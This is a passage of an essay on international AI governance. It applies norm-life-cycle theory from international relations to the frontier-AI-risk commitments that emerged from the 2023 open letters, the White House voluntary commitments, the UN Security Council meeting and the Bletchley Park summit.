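# The norm that states should manage catastrophic risks from frontier AI: its rise and stalling across the AI summits, 2023 to 2026

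## The norm and the stages a norm goes through

The frontier risk norm is the standard that states should manage catastrophic risks from frontier AI. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large-scale harm, such as mass-casualty misuse of a model or loss of human control over AI systems. Governments accepted the standard in writing at summits at Bletchley Park in England in 2023 and in Seoul in 2024. The next summit, in Paris in February 2025, shifted its focus to economic opportunity. The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign its statement, and both later renamed their safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks. New calls for action on AI safety followed at the United Nations and in Paris in autumn 2026.

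This sequence can be read in at least four ways. States may have reversed the norm, stopped invoking it without giving it up, moved the work to other forums, or never accepted it in more than words. Telling these apart takes some theory. Since the late 1980s, scholars of international relations have studied how norms arise and spread, and more recently how they decline, using cases from women's suffrage to landmines and whaling. None of them had AI in mind, and some of their ideas apply to it only loosely.

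### The three parts of the norm

The standard account, *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998), defines a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity. The actors here are states, so a company that tests its own models may be following a norm among companies, but not the frontier risk norm. Norms differ from other rules in that actors think they ought to follow them. Other states disapprove of breaches and praise compliance. Once a norm is thoroughly settled, they stop reacting to compliance because nobody considers doing otherwise.

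Talk of a single norm can hide several, as Finnemore and Sikkink warn. Political scientists slip into calling sovereignty or slavery a norm when each is a collection of norms whose mix has changed over time. The frontier risk norm also comes apart, into three claims:

- The danger: frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm.
- The duty: states have a duty to manage that danger.
- Joint action: states should manage it together.

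The danger is a forecast rather than a standard of behaviour, but the duty depends on it, so a government that dismisses the danger as fantasy has in effect rejected all three claims. A government can also accept the danger but deny the duty, on the ground that companies understand their models better than officials do. Or it can accept both, pass laws and test models at home, and still refuse to join an international declaration. Whether a government signed is therefore weak evidence of its position unless one knows which of the three claims the text contained and which of them the government objected to.

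Norms, like interests, cannot be observed directly, so Finnemore and Sikkink look for the justifications that states give for their actions. For example, the United States took trouble to explain why it had to keep using landmines in South Korea, which it would not have needed to do without an emerging norm against mines. They also keep the norm separate from the behaviour they want it to explain, since otherwise they could not ask whether norms change behaviour. So a government can breach the frontier risk norm while the norm still stands. It can also act in line with the norm for unrelated reasons, for instance by securing model files because it fears foreign spies.

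### From emergence to habit

Finnemore and Sikkink divide the life of a norm into emergence, cascade and internalization, and give each stage its own actors, motives and mechanisms.

Norms emerge through the work of norm entrepreneurs, people or bodies that try to persuade states to adopt a new norm. Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker who was at the battle of Solferino in 1859, later helped found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promoted the neutrality of medical staff and the wounded through the first Geneva Convention. Entrepreneurs like Dunant act from empathy, altruism or commitment to an idea. They name and dramatize a problem, and they have to compete with existing norms. Dunant and his colleagues had to win over commanders who treated captured medics and supplies as spoils of war. Entrepreneurs also need an organization to work from. Some found one for the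 purpose, while others use an existing body such as the United Nations or the World Bank, whose other work then shapes the norm. Before a norm spreads widely, states have usually written it into international rules or organizations, which clarifies what counts as a violation, although women's suffrage spread without this step.

In a norm cascade, states adopt a norm quickly because others have adopted it, even where no movement at home demands it. Early adopters, international organizations and networks of campaigners press the remaining states through praise and censure, monitoring, and sometimes material sanctions and incentives. Scholars call this socialization. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest three motives for the states that follow. The first is legitimacy, because a government with a reputation as a rogue state loses trust abroad, and its own citizens judge it partly by what other countries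 think. States also conform to show that they belong, and leaders want others to think well of them. None of these motives requires a government to believe in the norm, and a government that joined for its standing has less reason to stay once its peers stop caring.

Internalization is the stage at which states follow a norm as a matter of course, usually through law and routine, and public argument about it dies away. The important actors at this stage are professions and bureaucracies. Training teaches doctors, soldiers, lawyers and economists to value certain things above others, and the policies of the agencies that employ them come to reflect those values. Much of the rest of internalization comes from repetition. A modest example would be a safety institute whose engineers test every major model before release without anyone asking whether they should, if the routine outlasted a change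 of government.

Women's suffrage is an example of a norm that spread slowly at first and then quickly. After the Seneca Falls Conference of 1848, it took until 1930 for twenty states to adopt it, all under strong pressure from suffrage organizations at home. Some forty-eight more states followed in the next twenty years, many without domestic pressure.

Many norms never get past emergence. One hypothesis that Finnemore and Sikkink collect is that clear and specific norms do better than ambiguous ones. Another, from Sikkink's work with Margaret Keck, is that campaigns spread well across countries when they concern bodily harm to innocent people and the harm has a short causal chain. That would explain why the campaigns against slavery and for the vote succeeded while the temperance movement, which many of the same people organized, did not. The frontier risk norm is weak on both criteria.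 "Manage" is not a specific instruction, and although the norm concerns bodily harm, harm on a catastrophic scale has not yet occurred and experts dispute what would cause it.

### The tipping point and the landmine ban

The tipping point comes between emergence and cascade, when enough states, including critical ones, have adopted the norm. Finnemore and Sikkink offer two tests for it and call both tentative, since nobody had explained why norms tip or how to predict when they will. The first test is how many states have adopted the norm, as tipping rarely happens before about one third of all states have done so. The second is whether critical states have adopted it. A state is critical if the norm's purpose cannot be achieved without that state. Some states are also critical because of their moral standing.

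Finnemore and Sikkink's worked example is the campaign to ban anti-personnel landmines. By May 1997 some 60 states, about a third of the total, supported a ban. In mid-1997 France and Britain, both producers of mines, decided to back the treaty. Support from a state that neither made nor used mines could not have had the same effect. South Africa under Nelson Mandela brought moral weight, especially with other African governments. The norm cascaded in December 1997, when, by Finnemore and Sikkink's count, 124 states signed the Ottawa treaty. (They write "ratified", but ratifications came later.) The United States had first supported a ban and then refused the treaty, so a norm can cascade without the agreement of every critical state.

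A third of the 193 members of the United Nations is about 64 states, but for the frontier risk norm, whether critical states adopt it matters more than the number. The landmine ban is a less comforting precedent than it looks, because it protects civilians in every country that observes it, even if other countries stay out. An AI model that helps someone build a pathogen, or that escapes human control, could do harm even in countries with the strictest rules. If the United States or China, home to the leading developers, stayed out, this would therefore undermine the norm's purpose far more than their absence undermines the landmine ban.

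Two other cases suggest how reliable the tests are. *Things We Lost in the Fire* (Deitelhoff and Zimmermann 2013) examines the ban on commercial whaling, which the International Whaling Commission adopted in 1982. The commission is small, and the ban never had the support of even a third of the world's states. But every former whaling state except Norway approved it, and by the end of the 1980s commercial whaling had stopped. American pressure played a large part in this, because Congress had passed laws that threatened the fisheries of states that kept whaling. When only a few states carry on an activity, their support for a norm can matter more than the total number of states that support it.

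Their other case is the Responsibility to Protect, the principle that states must protect their populations from genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity, and that other states must step in when a state massively fails to do so. Governments adopted it by consensus at a United Nations summit in 2005, which formally satisfied both tests. Within months several states had retreated from their approval, and critics have doubted ever since that a real consensus existed. A summit text can therefore pass both tests when it is adopted without showing how deeply states accept the norm. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest a treaty's entry into force as a useful proxy for critical mass, but the AI summit declarations are not treaties and so never enter into force.

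### How norms weaken

The life cycle ends with internalization and has no stage for decline. Much of the research that followed treated established norms as stable, so any later challenge looked like damage. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann argue that the effect of a challenge depends on what the challengers dispute.

Contestation of application is a dispute over whether a norm applies to a given situation and, if so, what it requires. Such disputes are normal, because nobody who drafts a rule can foresee every case, and they can make the norm more precise. After a tropical storm struck Myanmar and its military rulers turned away foreign help, the French foreign minister Bernard Kouchner invoked the Responsibility to Protect, but other governments rejected the idea. The dispute established that the principle does not cover natural disasters unless the government is itself responsible for massive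 harm to its people.

Contestation of validity is a dispute over whether the norm should hold at all. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann find this in the whaling case, where objections moved from the terms of the ban to whether it was right to have one, and observers came to think both the ban and the commission were close to collapse. Erosion becomes likely when disputes turn to validity and when they continue without pause. The sign of erosion is that breaches become common and other states stop describing them as breaches.

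*International Norm Disputes* (2023) supports the distinction with a later comparison of six cases: the torture prohibition, the duty to prosecute under the International Criminal Court, whaling, the Responsibility to Protect, privateering and the transatlantic slave trade. Norms tended to weaken when challengers attacked the validity of their core claims, and stayed robust when the dispute concerned application and did not become permanent. In the four contemporary cases, whether challengers attacked a norm's validity depended on how fair they thought the international institutions' procedures were. In the two historical cases, the challengers' relative power mattered. Both explanations could apply to AI, where a few hosts drew up the guest lists and the strongest AI power was among the states that later declined to sign.

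Deitelhoff and Zimmermann also expect more disputes over application where a norm is abstract and where it demands action instead of restraint. The duty to manage catastrophic risks meets both conditions, so disputes over which models to test, what level of risk is intolerable or which body should decide would be expected even while the norm remains in force, and are not by themselves evidence of decay. However, Gallagher (2025), in *Farewell the Responsibility to Protect?*, cites a warning by the political scientist Jennifer Welsh that persistent disputes over how to apply the responsibility to protect have begun to affect its validity.

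Disputes about a norm's validity can be hard to separate from disputes about its application. A government that accepts that frontier AI may become dangerous but calls regulation premature appears to be disputing application, since its objection concerns timing. If it never names a condition under which regulation would be timely, the objection amounts to a denial of the duty. The classification also depends on which part of the norm is in dispute. A state that tests models at home but rejects international oversight contests the validity of joint action, but only the application of the duty.

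Diana Panke and Ulrich Petersohn have argued that norms can disappear altogether. *Why Some Norms Disappear?* (2012) identifies the trigger as active non-compliance that nobody punishes. *Norm challenges and norm death* (2016) examines when a challenge abolishes a norm instead of merely limiting it. On their definition, which Gallagher adopts, a norm is dead only when both violation has become the rule and actors no longer try to use the norm as a reference point. Human rights remain norms even though states routinely violate them, because governments still feel obliged to answer for the violations.

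Percy and Sandholtz (2022), in *Why norms rarely die*, reply that most reports of a norm's death are wrong. They re-examined four norms that other scholars had pronounced dead or dying, namely the norms against mercenaries, unrestricted submarine warfare and torture, and the rule that states declare war before fighting. In each case they found that the norm had become obsolete, been replaced or been modified instead. They argue that scholars make this mistake because they treat norms in isolation and measure their strength by compliance. Larger structures of rules support individual norms, and a norm that seems to be vanishing sometimes reappears later in altered form. In their view, a norm can die only when the whole area of social life it regulates disappears.

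Their argument is persuasive for old, deeply rooted norms such as the prohibition of torture, but less so for a standard that governments first wrote down in 2023. Finnemore and Sikkink note that many emergent norms fail before the tipping point, and such a norm may never take hold even if it doesn't disappear. The frontier risk norm is related to older norms, including the rules against biological and chemical weapons and the general duty of governments to protect their people. These would survive even if the AI summits had no lasting effect, but it is unclear whether they would be enough to extend that duty to AI.

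Norms can also decline gradually. Fazal and Gunitsky, in *How Norms Die*, propose a quick and a slow path, and point out that norms may weaken through challenges "at the edges" as well as through direct attacks. The people who resist a norm need as much study as those who promote it. Bloomfield (2015), in *Norm antipreneurs and theorising resistance to normative change*, objects that the literature has concentrated on norm entrepreneurs, who promote new norms, and so on the cases where they won. He adds the norm antipreneur, an actor who defends the status quo against a new norm. Antipreneurs have an advantage wherever the status quo is well entrenched, because they only need to block change. The status quo in AI in 2023 was that companies decided for themselves what to build and release. A government that wanted to keep it could decline to sign a text or agree to a weaker one, without having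 to repeal anything.

### Whether norms lie dormant

The literature has no settled concept of dormancy, though scholars often use the word and similar terms as descriptions. Gallagher writes that the Genocide Convention of 1948 lay dormant for decades. It received little attention during the Cold War, and in the 1970s and 1980s an observer could reasonably have asked whether it was a historical curiosity. It regained importance after the Cold War, and in December 2023 South Africa relied on it to bring a case against Israel at the International Court of Justice. Other scholars call the Responsibility to Protect "stalled". Percy and Sandholtz describe norms that fade and return, but classify the changes as obsolescence, replacement or modification. No account specifies how long a norm must be inactive to count as dormant, or how an observer could tell a dormant norm from an abandoned one before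 it revives.

A norm can be called dormant when states neither invoke nor extend it for a time but have not repudiated it and can take it up again. The last condition is the hardest to meet. The Genocide Convention remained law through the years when governments ignored it because it was a treaty, but a summit declaration has no legal force. For states to take up a norm based on a declaration again, something else has to survive, perhaps an institute with its staff and mandate, a domestic law, or a series of scientific reports.

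Gallagher also cautions against asking only whether a norm is dead, because its defenders can easily show that it is not and then overlook how bad its condition is. The Responsibility to Protect is not dead by any accepted definition. In 2021 the United Nations General Assembly voted 115 to 15, with 28 abstentions, to put it on its formal agenda. Yet governments that support it there often fail to mention it when one of the four crimes it covers occurs.

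### Signs that separate the four readings

Scholars disagree about how to measure the strength of a norm. The survey chapter *Theories of Norm Strength and Erosion in International Relations* (2025) reports that assessments vary widely and often lead to competing conclusions, because some researchers look at legal character and institutions, others at compliance and implementation, and others at the degree of agreement. It is safer to look at several kinds of evidence together. The table shows what to expect if each reading of the frontier risk norm is correct.

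| Evidence | Reversal | Dormancy | Shallow acceptance | Move to other forums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | Official texts deny the danger or the duty, or state a contrary rule | Texts leave the norm out without contradicting it | Texts were vague from the start, with no deadlines or tests | The same commitments appear in the texts of other bodies |
| Signatories | States refuse to sign and name the norm as the reason | States neither renew nor withdraw their support | Many states sign and few follow up | The same states sign elsewhere |
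| Institutions | Governments close the bodies or give them a contrary task | The bodies survive and their mandates do not grow | Governments never gave the bodies money or powers | Staff, money or mandates pass to other bodies |
| Conduct | Governments end testing and repeal rules | Existing practice continues at the same level | Conduct did not change after signing | The work goes on under another heading |
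| Justifications | Governments present the departure as right in itself | Governments keep silent or plead bad timing | Nobody asks for an excuse, even early on | Governments point to the other forum |

Governments' justifications are probably the best evidence for distinguishing a norm's reversal from the other possibilities. A government that breaks a promise and makes excuses still recognizes the promise. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann even suggest that an American breach of the torture ban could strengthen the ban, if the United States defended the breach as a valid exception or other states condemned it. Reversal is more likely when governments deny the duty outright and nobody protests. Silence is the weakest evidence because it fits dormancy, shallow acceptance and slow reversal equally well. Gallagher distinguishes avoiding a responsibility from rejecting it, but concedes that silence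 in the gravest cases does damage of its own.

New names are ambiguous too. Britain set up a Mass Atrocity Prevention Hub in 2022, and Gallagher found that its members either knew little about the Responsibility to Protect or deliberately avoided the term. He concludes that a principle can survive under another name. Whether it has done so in a given case can be judged by comparing the body's budget and tests before and after the name change, and by checking whether it still studies catastrophic harm or only a narrower set of threats.

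Judging whether states accepted the norm only shallowly requires evidence from 2023 and 2024, when support was at its height and demanded little of them. Reversal and dormancy both presuppose that states had accepted the norm, and what a government does after changing its policy cannot show whether it had. The earlier record can show whether governments passed laws, spent money, or accepted any limit that they would otherwise have refused. If they did not, their later silence may not mark a decline in the norm.

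More than one of these readings can be true at once. One state may have reversed its position while another never held one, and joint action may have collapsed while the duty survived in domestic law. If governments return to the subject and build on the commitments made at Bletchley Park and Seoul, that would suggest the norm had been dormant. If new signatories adopt a new text that does not refer to those commitments, that would look more like replacement, in Percy and Sandholtz's sense.

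### The summits

Four summits make up the series:

- Bletchley Park, November 2023: the AI Safety Summit, hosted by the United Kingdom.
- Seoul, May 2024: the AI Seoul Summit, hosted by South Korea together with the United Kingdom.
- Paris, February 2025: the AI Action Summit, hosted by France with India as co-chair.
- New Delhi, February 2026: the AI Impact Summit, hosted by India.

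## The open letters of 2023

In November 2022 the American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT, which had about 100 million monthly users by early 2023. Politicians had talked about dangerous AI before then, to little effect. When Boris Johnson, then British prime minister, warned the United Nations of "pink-eyed terminators" in 2019, no policy followed. Two open letters in the spring of 2023 led heads of government to take up the issue.

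### A pause and a priority

The first letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), was dated 22 March and came from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that has worked since 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale risks. The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It said the pause should be public and verifiable and include all key developers, and that governments should impose a moratorium if the companies could not arrange a pause quickly. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, which independent auditors would oversee. The letter also urged governments to speed up work on dedicated regulators, the tracking of large computing clusters, and liability for harm caused by AI.

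The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) answered the practical questions that the letter left open. The institute said that "more powerful than GPT-4" could mean any training run above a set amount of computation, and that rivals abroad could not catch up in six months. It conceded that the full list of reforms would take longer than six months, but said a pause could build the political will for them.

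Institute staff wrote the letter after consulting the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI organizations. By the end of March the institute counted more than 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors among the signatories, and the total number of signatories eventually passed 31,000. They included Elon Musk, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and the British technology entrepreneur Ian Hogarth. Pranksters added false names at first, and some genuine signatories expressed reservations about the letter.

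The second text, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, appeared on 30 May and was a single sentence of 22 words. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and ranks that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. The center, a non-profit in San Francisco, checked each signature by email or personal contact. Complex's *Artificial Intelligence Experts Warn That Minimizing ‘Risk of Extinction From AI’* put the number of signatories at more than 300. They included the two most cited computer scientists, Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, as well as professors from Chinese universities and a member of the United States Congress. The heads of three leading developers, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, also signed. No leader of Meta did, according to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

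The pause letter named who should act, what they should do and by when, so anyone could see that the companies did not pause. The one-sentence statement assigned no task to anyone, so nobody could breach it. It asserted the danger in the frontier risk norm but only hinted at the duty and at joint action, through the words "global priority". The organizers wanted it that way because they thought people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and they hoped to show experts and public figures how many others shared it. In a post announcing the statement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, they wrote of moving the subject further into the "overton window", the range of opinions people can express publicly without seeming extreme.

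### Britain decides to hold a summit

When the pause letter appeared, the British government had just decided to leave AI to existing regulators, who would govern its uses rather than the underlying technology. In its white paper of March 2023, the government said that specific rules for large language models would be "premature". It also announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce to build Britain's own AI capability and encourage adoption. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) traces how this policy came under pressure. In the House of Commons, the Conservative MP Damian Collins cited the pause letter and argued that companies should have to show that their systems are safe. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, predicted that the white paper would amount to "toothless exhortation".

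On 24 May the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. In their joint statement, published in the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), they listed risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats" and defended the white paper. According to Ritchie and colleagues, the three executives argued that Britain could lead an international summit on governing AI. In 2018 a House of Lords committee had already proposed a London summit, though on the ethics of AI.

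Sunak announced the summit on 7 June, eight days after the one-sentence statement. The UK government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) referred to the experts' warning of the previous week. It justified the summit by citing a "global duty" to ensure that AI is developed and adopted safely, and promised internationally coordinated action on the risks of frontier systems. The press release also advertised the size of Britain's AI industry and welcomed the American company Palantir's choice of Britain for its European AI headquarters. Concern about catastrophe and the wish for investment and standing evidently both favoured hosting a summit that summer.

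Five days later, Sunak (2023), in *PM London Tech Week speech*, told an audience of entrepreneurs that the "very pioneers of AI are warning us" about risks, including the most extreme. He wanted Britain to be home to global AI safety regulation, and announced that the three companies had promised early or priority access to their models for safety research. He also claimed that Britain was dedicating more money to AI safety than any other government. That money was the taskforce's £100 million, which ministers had first announced for national capability and adoption. But they turned the taskforce towards safety, appointed Hogarth, who had signed the pause letter, to lead it, and later renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce.

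*UK's regulatory approach to AI continues to shift* (2023), by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, described all this as a move away from an innovation-first approach and towards greater regulation. That description is more accurate about the move away from an innovation-first approach than about greater regulation. Sunak changed the government's priorities and diplomacy, but he proposed no law, and the existing regulators kept their role.

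It is unclear how much of the change the letters caused. Sunak met the executives six days before the one-sentence statement appeared, and the leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democracies, had already discussed AI safety at Hiroshima that month. ChatGPT would have drawn politicians' attention without any letter. The statement's clearest contribution was to provide a public reason for a decision that was probably already in preparation. The evidence for the pause letter's influence concerns individual people. The letter gave critics in Parliament an argument, and one of its signatories went on to run the taskforce.

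### The White House commitments

The American government asked the companies to act. On 4 May President Biden and Vice President Harris met the heads of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI and told them they were responsible for the safety of their products. On 21 July Biden announced voluntary commitments by those four companies and Amazon, Inflection and Meta.

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight commitments by AI companies. The first and most detailed is red-teaming, in which testers inside and outside the company try to make a model do harm. They would check whether it could help someone develop biological, chemical or radiological weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and whether it could control physical systems or copy itself. The companies also promised to share information about dangerous capabilities with one another and with governments,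 and to protect unreleased model weights, the numerical values that make up a trained system. The remaining commitments were to reward outsiders who report flaws, label AI-generated images and sound, publish each model's capabilities and limits, study bias and privacy, and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change.

Where the commitments mention particular models, they cover only those more powerful overall than any model already released, such as GPT-4. The pause letter had used almost the same threshold four months earlier, but its signatories had asked companies to stop training such models. The commitments allowed companies to train and release them, provided that they tested them and reported on the results.

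The commitments make companies, not states, responsible for safety. But the White House called them only a first step towards binding obligations and said that new laws, oversight and enforcement would be needed. The companies intended to keep to them until regulation covered the same issues. When eight more companies joined in September, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described the commitments as a bridge to government action. American officials had therefore accepted in writing that the state would have to act, but had not yet said how.

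Reporters noticed the gaps immediately. Claims Journal (2023) observed that the companies had agreed to some outside oversight without specifying who would audit them or hold them to account. Bloomberg Government's *Biden Vows to Stay ‘Vigilant’ on AI as Firms Unveil Safeguards* added that the package partly formalized what the large companies already did, and that the companies could release a model without an outside body's approval.

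American officials also wanted the commitments to support the British summit, according to the fact sheet in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The fact sheet lists twenty governments they had consulted, including Brazil, India, Kenya and Japan, but not China.

### The first Security Council meeting on AI

China took part in the Security Council's first formal meeting on AI, on 18 July. Britain held the council's presidency that month and made the meeting one of its signature events, according to Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Foreign Secretary James Cleverly presided.

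The UN Security Council's *9381st meeting* (2023), a verbatim record, shows that the language of the letters had reached the council. Secretary-General António Guterres said that AI's own creators had warned of "potentially catastrophic and existential risks", and that failure to act would be a dereliction of responsibility to present and future generations. He welcomed calls for a new United Nations body, with the International Atomic Energy Agency as one model. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that governments could not leave the development of AI to companies alone. He urged them to build the capacity to test models, because there were no standards for testing and companies therefore knew far more than the officials who dealt with them. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who had signed the one-sentence statement, said that AI carries a risk of human extinction in both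 the near and the long term, but insisted that current systems have no real understanding.

Governments were less focused on catastrophe. The United Nations' summary, *International Community Must Urgently Confront New Reality of Generative, Artificial Intelligence*, shows most of them dwelling on disinformation, cyberattacks and autonomous weapons. Cleverly warned that AI could help states and others seek weapons of mass destruction. Mozambique spoke of potentially catastrophic outcomes and asked for an intergovernmental agreement. The American representative focused on misinformation, cyber operations and military use. China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, said that companies should avoid developing technology with serious negative consequences. According to the South China Morning Post's *China says AI should not become a 'runaway horse'*, he also said that AI must not become a "runaway horse"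 and that the United Nations should coordinate the guiding principles. The United States and China thus agreed that AI needed some control, but they were concerned about different dangers and did not agree on where to address them. The meeting was a briefing and produced no commitments.

### The entrepreneurs and the norms they borrowed

The episode fits Finnemore and Sikkink's emergence stage in most respects. The Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety, non-profits that existed for this kind of work, acted as norm entrepreneurs. Scientists such as Hinton, who had left Google so that he could speak freely, lent them authority. Sunak and Guterres then used the larger platforms of a government and the United Nations. The new standard competed with the one in the British white paper. The entrepreneurs also tried to shape the new standard's wording. In September 2023 the Future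 of Life Institute proposed a declaration for governments to sign at the summit, as its *AI Safety Summits* records.

New norms usually build on older ones, and the two letters drew on different precedents. The pause letter cited human cloning, changes to the human germline, eugenics and gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more dangerous. In each case, the institute argued, society had stopped or restricted something scientists could do. Its staff also invoked the Asilomar conference of 1975, where researchers set rules for recombinant DNA experiments after a halt. The Center for AI Safety compared the risk from AI to pandemics and nuclear war, which governments try to prevent or contain while laboratories keep working on viruses and several states keep nuclear weapons. That comparison implies that the risk should be managed, which a government could accept without stopping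 any company.

Guterres himself noted that the nuclear comparison has limits, because AI models can cross borders with very little trace and private companies lead their development. Nuclear weapons and pandemics, unlike AI, had already killed people on a large scale. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, answered in the press release that the public had not worried about pandemics before COVID-19 either, and that institutions should exist before the harm occurs.

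The entrepreneurs' most unusual feature was that some of them ran the companies that the norm would govern. It was as if mine manufacturers had joined the campaign for the Ottawa treaty. Their support made the warning more credible, and both Sunak and Guterres relied on the fact that it came from the people building the technology. It also opened doors. The Security Council discussed AI less than four months after the pause letter. But a norm that spreads through a few executives and heads of government has a narrow base. If those people lose office or change their minds, few others have a stake in defending it. (Altman and Amodei did return to the subject, and addressed the Security Council themselves in September 2026.)

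### Distraction and self-interest

One of the critics' two main objections at the time was that talk of extinction drew attention away from harms that AI was already causing, such as discrimination, misinformation and the concentration of economic power. The Future of Life Institute replied that the concerns were compatible and pointed to its support for the European Union's AI Act and for American action against misleading claims about AI. The Center for AI Safety also said that governments should deal with present harms while preparing for later ones. These replies answer the charge that the groups were indifferent to present harms, but officials with limited time and staff might still neglect one problem for the other. The evidence from that summer is mixed. The White House commitments covered bias and privacy alongside weapons, while Britain redirected an existing taskforce towards frontier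 risks.

The other objection was that the warnings served the companies. The Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) asked whether the one-sentence statement was a marketing ploy, since a warning that a product could end humanity also advertises its power. A related criticism of the later proposals to regulate frontier models was that strict rules for the most capable systems might centralize power in a few hands. Clark raised a version of this worry before the Security Council, saying that governments unable to test models risked regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control its regulators.

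Self-interest is a poor explanation of the pause letter, which would have halted the leading companies' most valuable work and objected to leaving such decisions to "unelected tech leaders". Its organizers responded to the charge of hype by saying that AI systems were already matching people at many tasks, that several companies openly aimed to match them at almost all, and that the organizers might be wrong about how soon this would happen. Self-interest also does not explain why Hinton and Bengio signed the statement, but it is a more plausible explanation for the executives' signatures, because they could endorse a global priority without giving anything up.

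The White House commitments support the critics' case more than either letter does. The companies helped shape the commitments, and they already had strong commercial reasons to keep at least one of them, the protection of unreleased model weights. External testing and public reporting were greater concessions, but each company could largely decide how thorough to be. Binding rules would have been a better test of the executives' sincerity, but by the end of July 2023 neither the United States nor Britain had adopted any for frontier models.

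## Bletchley Park, November 2023

In a speech at the Royal Society in London on 26 October 2023, a week before the summit, Sunak complained that only the companies that built frontier models were testing them, and said that governments should not rely on those companies "marking their own homework". He also promised "not to rush to regulate", asking how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. Ritchie and colleagues quote both remarks. Sunak was asking other governments to recognize a danger while his own proposed no law to address it. The declaration that governments agreed at Bletchley Park on 1 November similarly combined alarm about the danger with restraint about regulating it.

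### The guest list and China

Britain chose which countries to invite. The summits had no fixed rules on membership, though *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) later proposed some. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union took part, including all the G7 members, as well as China, India, three African countries (Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda) and two Latin American countries (Brazil and Chile). Russia was absent. Britain had invited 30 countries, according to the list of panel members for the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*. Judging by the names on that list, the two invited countries that did not take part appear to have been Mexico and New Zealand.

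Strength in AI explains only part of the guest list. Velasco and colleagues suggest criteria such as a country's AI capabilities and its jurisdiction over leading developers, and identify sixteen possible core members, all of which attended Bletchley. The other thirteen participants, including Chile, Kenya and Ukraine, are not on their list. Britain presumably wanted participants from most regions as well as the countries that build the models.

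The invitation to China caused the most controversy. The deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, confirmed on the day of Sunak's speech that China had accepted (LBC, *China has accepted UK invite to AI summit, says Dowden*, 2023). Hours later, Sunak still would not say with "100% certainty" that Chinese officials would come (LBC, *UK will wait and see if China attends AI summit, says Sunak*, 2023).

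Rishi Sunak's predecessor, Liz Truss, asked him to withdraw China's invitation. In her letter, quoted in City AM's *‘No reasonable person’ can expect China to play by AI rules*, she argued that Beijing sees AI as a means of state control and a tool for national security. She recalled that Britain had ordered Huawei's equipment out of its 5G networks in 2020, and said no reasonable person would expect China to keep to anything agreed at such a summit. Chatham House's *Balancing China’s role in the UK’s AI agenda* (2023) noted that she wanted Britain to work with its allies. Another senior Conservative, Iain Duncan Smith, compared the invitation to "letting the cat in with canaries". *Liz Truss ‘deeply disturbed’ by Sunak’s invitation to China* (Forrest and Devlin, 2023) reported that critics had likened the government's stance to appeasement.

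Sunak's team thought that any agreement without China would mean far less, according to Ritchie and colleagues. In effect, the team treated China as a critical state. In a concession to the critics, Dowden said China would not attend some sessions, in which Britain preferred to work with "like-minded" countries, Dao Insights reported. A Chinese delegation attended the summit and endorsed the declaration.

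Truss's objection was about compliance, which carried less weight because the summit was not going to produce rules that China could break. But China's presence limited what the declaration could say, because a text that the United States, China and the European Union could all accept in one afternoon was unlikely to commit any of them to much.

### What the declaration asks of whom

The UK government published *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) on the summit's first day. Its first three paragraphs cover AI's benefits and familiar risks, such as bias and loss of privacy. In the fourth, on frontier AI, the governments wrote: "There is potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". The harm would come from frontier models' most significant capabilities, which people might deliberately misuse or developers might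 fail to control. The governments were most concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about models that amplify risks such as disinformation.

By endorsing this wording, governments accepted the first part of the frontier risk norm, that the danger exists. The wording is milder than the one-sentence statement of May 2023 and Sunak's language in the week of the summit, when he compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. The declaration does not contain the word "extinction", and "potential for" leaves open how likely the harm is. But a government that endorsed this paragraph would contradict itself if it later called the danger a fantasy.

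The governments were more definite about companies' duty to manage the danger than about their own. They declared that developers of unusually powerful and potentially harmful systems have "a particularly strong responsibility" for making them safe, through testing, evaluation and other measures. Later in the declaration, they described an "agenda" in which each country would build risk-based policies "to ensure safety", develop testing tools, and build up public-sector expertise. These policies could differ according to national circumstances and law. This is the closest the declaration comes to a duty of states, and it sets no minimum, so a country could claim to have met it with a policy of simply trusting companies' promises.

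Most of the promises concern joint action. The governments reasoned that many AI risks are international by nature, so countries should deal with them together. The table lists the main verbs used in the promises and what would count as a breach of each.

| Verb | Who | What follows it | What would breach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "resolve" (four times) | Governments | Work together on safe AI; intensify cooperation on frontier risks; support a research network; sustain a global dialogue and continue research | Leaving the talks or ending support for the research |
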